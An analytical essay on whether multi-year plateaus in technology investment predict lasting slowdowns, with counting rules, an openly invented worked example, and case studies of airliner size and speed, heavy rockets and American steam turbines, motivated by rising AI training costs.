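# Do multi-year plateaus in technology investment predict lasting slowdowns?

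## What counts as a plateau and what counts as a lasting slowdown

A plateau in technology investment is a period of several years in which spending on a fast-growing technology, or the size of its largest projects, stops rising. Airliners, power stations and chip factories have all had plateaus. Growth resumed after a few years in some cases but stopped for decades in others. What to expect after a plateau has become a practical question for artificial intelligence, where the cost of training a leading model has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

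One way to answer the question is to look at what happened after earlier plateaus. The base rate of an outcome is the share of comparable past cases that had it. If 20 comparable technologies stalled and 8 of them were growing again within ten years, the base rate of recovery within ten years is 40%. People tend to neglect base rates. In *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, Kahneman and Tversky found that both naive and sophisticated subjects picked the outcome that best matched their impression of the case and paid little attention to how common each outcome was. A forecaster with a good story about why a technology has hit its limits, or why it can't have, can make the same mistake.

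Most of the difficulty is in deciding which past cases are comparable. The set a forecaster chooses is called the reference class, and there is no uniquely correct one. The philosopher Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how it is classified, and argues that this is a problem for every major interpretation of probability. A stall in the building of AI data centres would count as a stall in computing hardware, a stall in large electrical projects, and an investment boom that levelled off, and those classes may well have different base rates. Counting rules don't solve this problem, but they make it harder for forecasters to decide case by case what counts as a plateau to get the answer they want.

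### Three series that people confuse

People who say that investment in a technology has flattened may mean any of three series. The largest build is the biggest single unit or project of that technology completed up to a given date, such as the largest turbine, airliner or AI training run (the computation that produces one model). The industry total is all spending on the technology in a year, or all its capacity. Performance is what the technology achieves for its users, such as speed, resolution or output per dollar.

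Any of these can stay flat while another grows. Wilson (2009), in *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies*, distinguished the size of the unit from the size of the industry. In wind power, both grew. Over about 30 years, the largest turbines went from the kilowatt range to 3–5 megawatts (MW), while total installed capacity grew by double-digit percentages every year. In gas-fired power, the industry kept growing after the largest unit stopped growing. A 1,200 MW steam turbine unit at Kostroma in the Soviet Union set the record in 1980 and was still the largest of its kind in 2000, where Wilson's data end. But about a decade after the oil shocks of the 1970s, gas plants were being built all over the OECD, the group of developed countries.

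The largest project can also grow while total additions stay flat. For example, an industry that builds ten 100 MW plants one year and five 200 MW plants the next has doubled the size of its largest plant but added the same capacity each year.

Performance per dollar need not follow investment. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips was nearly flat from 2023 to the middle of 2024, while the computing power sold each quarter grew very fast (roughly sixfold in 2023). Performance per dollar then about doubled as a new generation of chips took over. Since 2023 it has risen by an average of 49% a year in constant dollars. At that pace, a budget frozen for three years would still buy about 3.3 times as much computing at the end as at the start.

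Each series can also mislead. Wilson used cumulative capacity, which counts everything ever installed, including plants that had since closed. That suited his purpose because it smooths out jumps and keeps the whole history, but it makes plateaus hard to see. An industry that installs 10 units every year is flat, yet its cumulative total doubles between the tenth year and the twentieth. The industry total here is therefore always an annual figure. The largest build is a record to date, so it cannot fall. In *Skyscraper Height and the Business Cycle*, Barr, Mizrach and Mundra (2014) separated a list of 14 record-breaking towers, which only goes up, from the tallest building finished each year in the United States, which goes up and down a good deal.

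### The S-curve

Many people read a plateau as the end of growth because they have an S-curve in mind. An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. The usual version is the logistic function:

y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, b sets the steepness, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date at which the series reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. Well before t₀, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / b. The series takes ln 81 / b to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. If a technology followed this curve and doubled every four years early on, it would therefore take about 25 years to go from 10% to 90%.

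It is hard to tell how far along an S-curve a technology is. Modis (2007), who estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 such curves, reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that when the data cover half the curve and are uncertain by about 10%, the estimated ceiling can be off by 20% in either direction at 95% confidence. Fitting programs also tend to underestimate the ceiling, because they flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. Even after correcting for this bias, Modis forecast a number of American Nobel laureates that turned out 18% too low ten years later. Wilson accepted a logistic fit for an industry only if the data had already passed 60% of the estimated ceiling, which excluded wind power everywhere except Denmark.

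A recent AI example shows how a slowdown can be called too early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It has described the growth of this "time horizon" as exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They said the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so given the time horizons of mid-2025 models, theirs implied a ceiling of a few hours. Within months, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about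 as far as METR's tasks can measure reliably.

Even a real ceiling may be temporary, because one S-curve can follow another. Wilson gives the example of American electricity. Its first phase of growth, in which it replaced watermills and gaslight, levelled off before the Second World War. Televisions, air conditioning and other new uses then drove a second phase. A logistic curve fitted in the late 1930s could have matched the existing data very well and still been wrong about the next thirty years.

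### Rules for counting

Economists who study slowdowns in national economies have had to write explicit rules for what counts as one. In *Growth Slowdowns Redux*, Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2013) counted a slowdown only if income per head had grown by at least 3.5% a year for seven years, average growth over the next seven years was at least two percentage points lower, and income per head was above $10,000 in constant prices. These thresholds are debatable, but anyone who applies them to the same data will get the same list of slowdowns.

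For technologies, a plateau is a stretch of at least three years in which a formerly fast-growing series never rises more than 10% above its earlier peak. It begins in the year of the peak and ends when the series first passes that margin. "Formerly fast-growing" is the least precise part of the definition because technologies differ too much for a single percentage growth threshold. At a minimum, the series must have doubled at least twice before the peak, so that its earlier growth rate can be measured.

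A resumption is growth after the plateau at half the earlier rate or more, so the doubling time is at most twice as long as before. We measure the rate from the end of the plateau to the date of the check, over at least three years, so that a single large unit finished the year before doesn't determine the result. A lasting slowdown means no resumption by the date of the check, and we check at both 10 and 25 years after the plateau began.

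We set the minimum length of a plateau at three years because large projects arrive one at a time and are slow to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Barr and colleagues use two years as the average for New York towers. A year or two without a new record may therefore only mean that the next record project is still under construction. Counting such gaps would add many pauses that nearly all ended quickly, making resumption look close to certain. A ten-year minimum would make resumption look less likely, because it would keep only the plateaus that had already lasted a long time. Three years is still short for slow projects, such as the Twin Towers, the first of which opened almost seven years after its announcement.

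The 10% margin allows for measurement error and excludes trivially small records. It has little downside, because a series that doubles every four years grows by 10% in about seven months. It will not cover every error, though. When Modis rechecked American AIDS statistics after ten years, the old values had changed by up to 80%.

Investment has to be measured in constant prices. With inflation of just over 3% a year, a budget that buys the same amount every year rises by 10% in three years, so a plateau in real terms looks like growth.

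Using completion dates rather than order dates is more debatable, because orders come closer to the investment decision. The developers of the Empire State Building announced it in August 1929, the month the American business cycle peaked, and it opened in April 1931, deep in the slump. A series of completions will always lag in this way. But it includes only what gets built, whereas announced projects can shrink, be delayed or be cancelled. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. In a series of completions, Colossus 2 remains the largest build until Hyperion opens.

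Using the same type of date throughout matters most. The Skyscraper Index, a timeline by the bank economist Andrew Lawrence, pairs record towers with financial crises, and Barr (2024) complains that it never settles on announcement, groundbreaking, topping out or opening. The dates that Barr and colleagues collected show how much the choice matters. The gap between the Empire State Building and the Twin Towers is nearly 40 years by opening and a little over 34 by announcement. The Sears Tower opened in September 1973. Its successor as record holder, the Petronas Towers, opened officially in September 1999 but had its first occupants in January 1997, so whether a new record came within 25 years depends on which of those dates counts as completion. Entry into service is the better choice because other technologies have that date too.

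The ten-year check leaves time for several rounds of building and is about as far ahead as most investment plans reach. The 25-year check leaves time for a second S-curve. Statisticians call a plateau that has not ended yet a censored case because its full length is unknown. Such a plateau may also be too recent for one or both checks. Eichengreen and colleagues had the same problem when they studied countries. They could identify slowdowns from 2001–2003 in Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Spain and the United Kingdom only after they had three more years of data.

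A plateau also differs from a dip and from a fall. In a one-year dip, the industry total drops but soon rises above its old peak, well within the three years. The largest build cannot dip. In a fall, the series drops more than 10% below its peak and stays there for at least three years, as refining capacity in the OECD and the former Soviet bloc did after 1979. Read literally, the plateau rule includes falls. They should stay in the count under their own label, because leaving them out would remove some of the worst outcomes from the base rate.

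A plateau can have four outcomes, the last of which can occur alongside any of the others. Growth may resume at about the old rate, for which three-quarters of that rate is a reasonable threshold. It may resume more slowly, at between half and three-quarters of the old rate. It may fail to resume, which includes growth at less than half the old rate. Or growth may continue in another measure, as when the record for the largest steam turbine unit in a gas-fired plant did not rise while construction of gas plants boomed. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), which models progress as irregular steps and waits, gives an example from computer monitors, where makers of cathode-ray tubes competed mainly on resolution until liquid-crystal displays arrived and offered compactness. A technology can have a lasting slowdown in its largest build while thriving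 by another measure, so a forecaster has to say which measure the forecast is about.

### Missed doublings: an invented series

How much a plateau matters depends on how fast investment was growing before it. Plateaus can be compared by their number of missed doublings, which is the length of the plateau divided by the doubling time before it. Twelve flat years amount to less than one missed doubling if investment had been doubling every 15 years, but six if it had been doubling every two. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives for training costs, three flat years would amount to more than five missed doublings.

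The closest precedent for counting missed doublings is *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from the research group AI Impacts, though it is designed to find sudden jumps. It measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a series stands at 600 units, has been gaining 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. Missed doublings apply the same idea to periods of little change.

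The table shows the cost, in constant prices, of the largest plant in an invented technology. A larger plant opens every year or two up to 1976 and again after 1988, and the table gives only selected years from those periods. Between 1976 and 1988, it lists every plant that set a new record.

| Year completed | Cost of largest plant (millions) | Multiple of 1976 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5 | 0.03 |
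| 1960 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 1968 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 1976 | 160 | 1.00 |
| 1980 | 168 | 1.05 |
| 1984 | 172 | 1.08 |
| 1988 | 200 | 1.25 |
| 1995 | 400 | 2.50 |
| 2001 | 720 | 4.50 |

The cost of the largest plant rose from 10 million in 1960 to 160 million in 1976. That is four doublings in 16 years, so the former doubling time is four years. The 10% margin above the 1976 peak is 176 million. The plants of 1980 and 1984 cost less than that and the 1988 plant cost more, so the plateau lasted 12 years, or 12 / 4 = 3 missed doublings. On the old trend, the largest plant of 1988 would have cost 1,280 million.

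At the ten-year check in 1986, the record cost is 172 million and the plateau is still running, so the case counts as a lasting slowdown. By the 25-year check in 2001, growth has resumed at about 57% of the old rate. The cost rose from 200 million in 1988 to 720 million in 2001, which is 1.85 doublings in 13 years, or one every seven years. Growth counts as resumed if the cost doubles at least once every eight years.

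Growth resumed, but it did not catch up with the old trend. Someone who assumed in 1976 that the old trend would continue would have expected the largest plant of 2001 to cost about 12 billion, some 17 times the actual figure.

The verdict also depends on the rules. Without the 10% margin, the plants of 1980 and 1984 each count as a new record that ends a plateau. The 12-year plateau becomes three four-year plateaus, and a base rate would include three cases instead of one. In current prices, with inflation of 4% a year, the plant of 1988 costs twice as much as the plant of 1976, and the flat stretch looks like slow growth. If a resumption required three-quarters of the former rate instead of half, the technology would still be in a lasting slowdown in 2001.

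Choosing the former trend also takes judgement. AI Impacts averages the growth rate between a first and a last data point. Its researchers pick the first point by eye, usually choosing a new one when growth has clearly sped up. In the invented series, starting the trend in 1950 gives a doubling time of 5.2 years and only 2.3 missed doublings, while starting it in 1960, after growth sped up, gives three missed doublings.

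Data revisions can also change which episodes count as slowdowns. When Eichengreen and colleagues applied the same rules to a newer edition of the same international income data, slowdowns they had previously identified in Argentina, Chile and Malaysia no longer qualified, while Austria in 1960 and Mexico in 1980 joined the list. South Korea's main slowdown moved from 1997 to 1989. They also found that many countries had slowed down twice, as Japan did in the early 1970s and again in the early 1990s. Investment in a technology can also slow twice, and it may then count as resumed when judged after 10 years but as a lasting slowdown when judged after 25.

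## The largest unit and the whole industry: aviation

Airliners almost stopped getting bigger in the 1980s, but air travel kept growing for decades afterwards. A forecast based only on the size of the largest aircraft would have missed most of what happened to the industry. The speed of airliners and the size of rockets also plateaued, for different reasons.

### Airliner size

Wilson measures an airliner's capacity in passenger-kilometres, the number of passengers it can carry multiplied by the distance it can fly with them. This is the most transport one aircraft can provide in one flight. Three aircraft in his data show how the record for capacity changed.

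| Aircraft | Year | Passengers | Range (km) | Capacity (million passenger-km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707-100 | 1958 | 110–140 | 6,700 | 0.75 |
| Boeing 747-300 | 1983 | 565–608 | 12,500 | 7.0 |
| Airbus A380 | 2007 | 555–822 | over 15,000 | 8.4 |

From 1958 to 1983, the capacity of the largest airliner rose more than ninefold, which is 3.2 doublings, or one every 7.8 years. In the next 24 years it rose by 20%, about a quarter of a doubling. At the old rate it would have doubled three more times by 2007, reaching about 60 million passenger-km, which would have required some 4,000 seats on an aircraft with the A380's range.

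On these figures, all of the growth after 1983 came from range, because the 8.4 million figure is based on 555 seats in the A380, ten fewer than in the 747-300. Range can grow by another third at most, because airliners can already fly 15,000 km and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Any large increase in capacity would have to come from more seats.

The figures also depend on how closely airlines pack the seats. The 565 seats used for the 747-300 are a dense layout, while the 555 used for the A380 are at the low end of its range. For the slightly later 747-400, Wilson gives a maximum of 660 seats and a typical layout of 416, which has more of the cabin in first and business class. If every aircraft has its maximum number of seats, the record rises from 7.5 million passenger-km for the 747-300 to 8.9 million for the 747-400 in 1989 and 12.3 million for the A380. Growth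 after 1983 is then 0.7 of a doubling instead of 0.25.

Using maximum seating also changes the number of plateaus. By that measure, the 747-400 has 18% more capacity than the 747-300, which is outside the 10% margin, so the single 24-year plateau becomes one of six years followed by one of 18. The overall verdict does not change. Capacity doubled about every eight years before 1983, but afterwards it grew at a rate that would double it in 34 years. To count as a resumption, growth would need to double capacity in about 17 years or less.

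The plateau probably started well before 1983 if size is measured by engine power. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, puts the total power of the 707's engines at 70 MW and the A380's at around 300 MW, and dates the rapid growth to the 11 years between the 707 and the first 747 in 1969. His thrust figures for the first 747 imply a little over 200 MW, so roughly three-quarters of the doublings between the 707 and the A380 had happened by then. The conversion from thrust to power is rough (an alternative method gives values about a third lower), but it suggests that the 7.8-year doubling time averages a decade of very fast growth with a slower period afterward.

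Air travel did not slow down in the same way. World passenger traffic, the distance flown by all passengers in a year, more than tripled between 1983 and 2007. This is over one and a half doublings, while the largest aircraft grew by a quarter of a doubling. Airlines carried the extra passengers mostly by buying more aircraft and flying them more often. In the 1990s, Boeing and Airbus together built about three jets every two days. According to Wilson, the number of jets grew continually for 50 years, while the largest jet grew mostly in the first ten.

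Airliner size therefore counts as a lasting slowdown at both checks. In 1993, ten years after the 747-300, the plateau was still continuing, based on the seating in the table. It had lasted 24 years, or about three missed doublings, by the time the A380 entered service. By 2008 the A380 had passed the 10% margin, but no larger airliner followed, and Airbus delivered the last of about 250 A380s in 2021. The case also counts as growth in another measure, because the industry total kept rising.

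Demand was the main cause. Airbus planned a longer A380 but never built it because too few airlines wanted one. An airline with 800 passengers a day between two cities can fly them all on one very large aircraft or on three smaller ones at different times, and travellers value the choice. Wilson's data fit this explanation. On his fitted S-curves, engine power rose from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 19 years for the largest jet and 38 years for the average new jet. He attributes such gaps to demand for units of many different sizes.

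Fuel use and airport limits also discouraged larger aircraft. By the 2010s, smaller aircraft with two newer engines could match the A380's fuel use per passenger, which removed much of the reason to fly a bigger one. The A380's wingspan is just under 80 metres, the limit for the largest standard class of airport, so a wider aircraft would have needed folding wings or rebuilt airports. Airbus could have paid to work around these limits, but it had little reason to do so when few airlines would buy the aircraft.

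### Which grows first, the unit or the industry?

The history of jets resembles a pattern that Wilson found in several energy technologies. An industry starts by building many small units. The units then get much bigger over a fairly short period, and once their size levels off, the industry keeps growing by building more of them. Coal power grew mainly by adding units for about 50 years. Most of the increase in unit size came between 1950 and 1970, and in the late 1970s the industry went back to growing mainly by adding units.

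Wilson measured the first phase from the first commercial unit until new units reached 10% of the eventual maximum size. It lasted about 40 years and 3,500 units for hydroelectric power, and about 50 years and more than 775 units for coal. Nuclear power took only 10 years and 25 units. His explanation is that engineers need time to find and fix problems on small units before they can safely build large ones.

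That comparison doesn't include jet airliners, which would fit the pattern badly. The 707's engines already had almost a quarter of the A380's power, so by the same measure jet airliners had no first phase. Manufacturers had presumably done much of their experimenting on propeller airliners and military jets. Whether a technology follows the pattern can therefore depend on where its history is taken to start.

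*Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies* (Wilson, 2012) reports that an industry's fastest growth can come up to 20 years after the increase in unit size. In Wilson's earlier work, the jet industry also grew slowly and late compared with the size of its aircraft. Industries tended to grow faster when their units were getting bigger at the same time rather than well beforehand.

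Part of this lag is arithmetic, because the capacity an industry adds in a year is the number of units it builds times their average size. While units are getting bigger, additions keep rising unless the number built falls enough to cancel the effect. The peak year for additions therefore tends to come after most of the growth in size, and Wilson's cumulative measure of the industry grows fastest in that year. Some lag would appear even in an industry that built the same number of units every year, so the 20-year lag doesn't measure how long an industry takes to respond to larger units.

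Wilson found that unit size went through its S-curve faster than the industry did for jets, coal, nuclear power and oil refineries, but more slowly for gas and wind power. Gas plants work well at many sizes, so the industry could expand without waiting for the largest turbines. Wind turbines could connect to an existing electricity grid. In Denmark, total wind capacity levelled off while manufacturers were still bringing out larger turbines, the opposite of what happened in aviation.

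Nuclear power is a different kind of exception. Its units grew very early and very fast, but the industry in developed countries had nearly stopped adding capacity by 2000. Wilson argues that the rapid increase in size made reactors more complex, which raised costs and contributed to the slowdown. A plateau in the size of the largest unit can therefore be followed by decades of industry growth, as with jets, or come not long before the industry stalls, as with nuclear power.

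It is harder to say how often each of these happens, because Wilson studied only technologies that had succeeded and were mature enough for their growth to show signs of levelling off. He advises caution about applying the results to others. He found that among industries that became large, the largest unit often stopped growing first. A base rate would be the share of industries that went on to grow, among all technologies whose largest unit had stopped growing. His sample leaves out technologies that stalled early and disappeared, which would lower that share.

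### Airliner speed

Speed is a measure of performance rather than investment, but aircraft makers in the 1960s invested heavily because they expected it to keep rising. A typical airliner of the mid-1930s cruised at about 300 km/h, and the Boeing 707 at about 900. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that began scheduled flights in January 1976, cruised at about 2,150 km/h, just over twice the speed of sound at its cruising height. Cruising speed had doubled nearly three times in 40 years, or about once every 14 years. Boeing designed the 747 for easy conversion to freight because it assumed that supersonic aircraft would soon take the 747's passengers.

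No airliner faster than Concorde has entered service since 1976. Airliner speed met the test for a lasting slowdown at both the ten-year check in 1986 and the 25-year check in 2001. The plateau has now lasted 50 years, equal to between three and four missed doublings, and is still censored because it has not ended. Counting only records also misses a fall in speed after Air France and British Airways stopped flying Concorde in 2003. Passengers have since flown at roughly the speed of the 707.

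Boeing beat Lockheed in a government competition to build an American supersonic airliner, with a design for 250 to 300 passengers and a cruising speed approaching Mach 3. The government had agreed to pay 75% of the development costs. Airlines doubted from the start that the aircraft would be profitable, and opponents warned about sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer. Congress ended the funding in 1971, and the aircraft never flew.

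From February 1964, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 sonic booms over six months to test how much noise the public would accept. According to the final report, the overwhelming majority of residents felt they could learn to live with the booms, but the FAA had stopped the tests early after complaints of damage. In 1973 it banned civil supersonic flight over land. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, attributes the ban to opinion surveys in which people worried about the noise.

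The ban does not explain the whole plateau. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) calls it a hurdle that has stalled the development of new supersonic airliners, but Congress had ended the American programme two years before the ban, partly for fear of sonic booms. The ban also did not apply over the oceans. Concorde could cross the Atlantic at full speed, yet only 14 aircraft entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. They burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747.

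A later American attempt also failed. From 1990 to 1999, NASA ran a research programme for an airliner that would carry 300 passengers at Mach 2.4, with tickets costing only slightly more than on ordinary flights. Manufacturers were meant to decide in 2002 whether to build it, but the programme never went beyond a study. The plateau most likely occurred because fuel costs made supersonic flight expensive and noise rules then removed many of the routes over which a manufacturer could have spread its development costs. The two causes are hard to separate, because an aircraft with cheaper seats would have gained more from flying over land.

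The rules may now change. In June 2025, an executive order required the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed that date and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. It would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom at ground level does not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde.

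Pilots could meet that limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, flying at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the boom upwards before it reaches the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with its small XB-1 test aircraft in February 2025. In March 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow such flights and sent it to the Senate.

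None of this is a resumption yet. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that the FAA calls the proposal a first step. Manufacturers also need new noise standards for take-off and landing before they can certify a supersonic airliner, and Free Times reports that the agency hopes to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027. Environmental groups are preparing to oppose the change.

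Even if the rules pass, their effect on speed may be modest. Mach cutoff works only up to about Mach 1.3, roughly one and a half times the speed of today's airliners. Maharishi says the change would allow jets to fly from New York to London in three hours, but that route is almost entirely over water, and Concorde flew it in about three and a half hours with the ban in force. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is designed to fly at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde. If it enters service, passengers will again be able to fly faster than sound, but the airliner speed record will still date from 1976. A forecaster would see a recovery only by measuring the fastest airliner in service instead of the fastest to date.

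### Heavy rockets

The largest rockets stopped growing because the US government, their only customer, stopped buying them. It had paid for the Saturn V to send astronauts to the Moon. The rocket first flew in 1967 and last flew in 1973. No company needed to lift such heavy loads, so there was nobody else to order a larger rocket, or even another Saturn V. Satellites continued to launch on smaller rockets.

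No rocket with clearly more thrust reached orbit within 25 years of the Saturn V's first flight, so this counts as a lasting slowdown at both checks. NASA's Space Launch System and SpaceX's Starship have since flown with more thrust, but too late to change either result. Because the checks end at 25 years, they can't distinguish a very long interruption from a permanent end.

Concorde and the American supersonic airliner also depended on governments, but they had to attract airlines and passengers too. The Saturn V had only one customer, so a change in political priorities was enough to stop rockets from getting larger, even though engineers could have built bigger ones. A forecaster could not have predicted this from rocket sizes before 1967 and would have learned more from NASA's budget.

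## Interruptions and limits: energy

A technology can plateau because of outside events, such as a depression or a war, or because larger units stop working well enough to justify their cost. The difference matters to forecasters because growth should resume once an outside event has passed, while a technical limit may last. Steam turbines in American power stations had a plateau of each kind, though each had some causes of the other kind too. The first began in 1929 and the second in the early 1970s, and each lasted about 25 years or more.

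### Steam turbines in 1929 and 1972

In a steam power station, a boiler burns fuel to make high-pressure steam, which spins a turbine connected to a generator. Engineers call the three together a unit. Larger units cost less per megawatt of capacity. *Forward into the Past* (Gordon, 1992) gives the engineers' rule of thumb that 1% more capacity adds 0.6% to the cost, so a unit with twice the capacity costs about 50% more.

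Utilities therefore bought ever larger turbines. Samuel Insull's company in Chicago installed a 5 MW turbine in 1905, 12 MW machines in 1911 and a 208 MW unit in 1929, according to Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, an average of one doubling every four and a half years.

The 208 MW unit, called State Line, stood on the border between Indiana and Illinois and was 30% larger than any other in the world. According to ASME's *#24 State Line Generating Unit 1*, it kept the record until December 1953, when an Ohio utility started a 213 MW unit. That 2% gain was too small to end the plateau under the 10% rule, but units then grew so quickly that the record was probably more than 10% above State Line's within a year. By 1965 the largest American unit had a capacity of 1,000 MW.

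The plateau therefore lasted about 25 years, or between five and six missed doublings. State Line counts as a lasting slowdown at the ten-year check in 1939 and again at the 25-year check in 1954, because growth had not yet resumed. A check five years later would have shown the largest unit growing at more than four-fifths of its old rate. The 25-year result is correct under the rules, but it would have been a poor guide to the next decade because growth was about to resume.

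The Depression and the Second World War were the main causes of the halt. Factories closed or cut production in the early 1930s, leaving utilities with more capacity than they needed. During the war, turbine makers also had to supply the navy.

Even without these events, growth in unit size would soon have had to slow, though not necessarily stop. State Line alone made up 14% of the Chicago district's power supply. The industry's output had been doubling roughly every ten years, much more slowly than the size of the largest unit. If both trends had continued, a single unit would have supplied the whole district by the early 1950s, and any fault in it would have blacked out the city.

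Gordon thinks technology also held back unit size in the 1940s. In 1948, 58% of new units were below 50 MW, and the plants that opened between 1947 and 1950 averaged two units each. He argues that utilities would have bought one large unit instead of several small ones if manufacturers had offered it at a lower cost per megawatt. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. A utility might also want two units so that it can keep running when one fails. But Gordon also cites Hirsh's finding that steels developed for wartime aircraft and artillery let engineers design larger components after the war. If Hirsh is right, the war delayed larger units but also helped make them possible.

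This plateau might not appear in a different dataset. *Lessons from the History of Technology and Global Change* (Wilson and Grubler, 2011) describes the largest coal units built each year as typically between 10 and 50 MW for the industry's first half-century. By that description, State Line is an exception, if it is included at all, and there seems to be no halt in 1929.

After 1965, growth in the record slowed again. The record for an American unit rose from 1,000 MW in 1965 to 1,300 MW in 1972, a gain of 30%. The largest coal unit in Wilson's worldwide data, which end in 2000, is the 1,400 MW Zimmer unit of 1991 in Ohio. That is 8% more than the 1972 record, so the plateau had not ended by 2000. It counts as a lasting slowdown at both the ten-year check in 1982 and the 25-year check in 1997. The record doubled about every seven years between 1953 and 1972, and at that rate it would have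 doubled four more times by 2000.

### Why units stopped growing in the 1970s

Hirsh and Sovacool call the cause "technological stasis", meaning the end of the improvements that had made electricity cheaper for decades. Fuel efficiency stopped improving first. Thomas Edison's power station of 1882 turned 2.5% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, and the best steam plants of the 1960s managed about 40%. The theoretical limit was about 48%, but getting closer to it required hotter steam and expensive steels. Gordon reports that typical units of the 1960s ran 100 degrees hotter than those of the 1950s, which made corrosion fifty times faster. Utilities found the most efficient plants too unreliable and went back to ordering ordinary ones.

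With efficiency no longer rising, manufacturers relied more heavily on size. Before the war, they usually let a new size of unit run for some time and fixed its faults before designing a larger one. After the war, demand rose so fast that they began designing the next size before they had any experience with the last. Gordon calls the older method design by experience and the newer one design by extrapolation.

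The faults appeared once the units were in service. Turbine blades twisted and cracked, partly because a 7-pound blade in a large turbine had to withstand as much as 33 tons of force. Ash built up in the furnaces. Utilities found that units above 600 MW could be out of service up to five times as much as units of around 100 MW. They also moved away from supercritical boilers, which are designed for very high steam pressure. These boilers' share of new installations fell from 63% in 1970–74 to 6% in 1981–82.

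More downtime alone did not make large units a bad purchase. Joskow and Rose, whose figures Gordon cites, found that 100 MW units were available 82.8% of the time between 1969 and 1980, compared with 62.6% for 900 MW units. By the engineers' rule of thumb, a 900 MW unit costs less than four times as much as a 100 MW unit, so even after allowing for the extra downtime, it would cost about 45% less per megawatt available on average. The calculation leaves out repairs, extra maintenance staff and the power a utility has to buy when 900 MW stops at once. A 500 MW unit would also have provided most of the saving in construction cost with less of the risk.

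Growth in demand slowed at about the same time. American electricity consumption grew by an average of 7% a year from 1920 to 1973, then by about 2.4% a year over the next 30 years. At 7% growth, the customers of a utility with 5,000 MW of demand would need all the output of a new 1,300 MW unit within three and a half years. At 2.4%, that would take almost ten years, during which the utility would be paying for capacity it couldn't sell. High interest rates in the 1970s made the wait more expensive.

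The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 then helped small plants compete. It encouraged cogeneration plants, which make electricity and use the leftover heat in industry. Many had a capacity of less than 100 MW. Hirsh and Sovacool note that such plants were quicker to build, put less money at risk, and could match the price of power from the utilities' own large units.

Gordon tried to separate the technical explanation from the one based on demand. If demand had been the main obstacle, he argued, units should have started growing again after 1983, when the real price of electricity began to fall. His data show no such growth, but they end in 1987, which is a short test given how long a power station takes to plan and build. Wilson's figures show none up to 2000 either. Timing also supports the technical explanation, because serious faults appeared in equipment made in the early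 1960s, a decade before the energy crisis. It also rules out environmental regulation as the original cause, since utilities' main response to regulation came after the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, although regulation did add to their costs later.

Technical faults do not explain why the plateau lasted so long, because manufacturers fixed many of them. For Westinghouse turbines and generators, the rate of forced outages after the first year of service fell from 9% for equipment shipped in 1965–69 to 0.5% for equipment shipped in 1980–84. Some of that improvement may have come from more cautious designs, but unreliability probably no longer ruled out larger units in the 1990s. Most plausibly, technical problems ended the growth in size, and slow demand and competition from small plants then gave utilities little reason to try again.

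### Could an observer in 1935 or 1980 have told them apart?

In 1935, the Depression was an obvious outside explanation for why nobody was ordering a unit larger than State Line. An observer also had good evidence that the technology was still improving. According to Invention & Technology's *Port Washington Power Plant*, a plant that opened that year at Port Washington, Wisconsin, was the most fuel-efficient steam power station in the world and remained so for many years.

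There was also evidence for a limit. Power Magazine's description of a 115 MW unit from the early 1930s mentions a claim that its generator rotor was the largest forging ever made in the United States. The unit had little more than half the capacity of State Line, which presumably split its output between several generators. A pessimist could reasonably have concluded that steelworks could not make the parts for anything much bigger.

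The optimist who expected growth to resume when the Depression ended would have been right about the cause of the interruption but probably wrong about its length. They would have allowed perhaps five or ten years, but the war prolonged the delay, which nobody could have predicted from turbine data. A forecaster can therefore identify an interruption correctly and still have little basis for estimating how long it will last.

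By 1980, the evidence of a technical problem was much stronger. The table shows Gordon's averages for newly built American fossil-fuel plants. The capacities are for whole plants, which can have more than one unit.

| Years | Average capacity of new plants (MW) | Output per employee (million kWh a year) | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–50 | 85 | 8.2 | 64% |
| 1957–59 | 221 | 22.5 | 65% |
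| 1966–68 | 651 | 39.2 | 59% |
| 1972–74 | 862 | 30.9 | 44% |
| 1978–80 | 818 | 18.8 | 42% |

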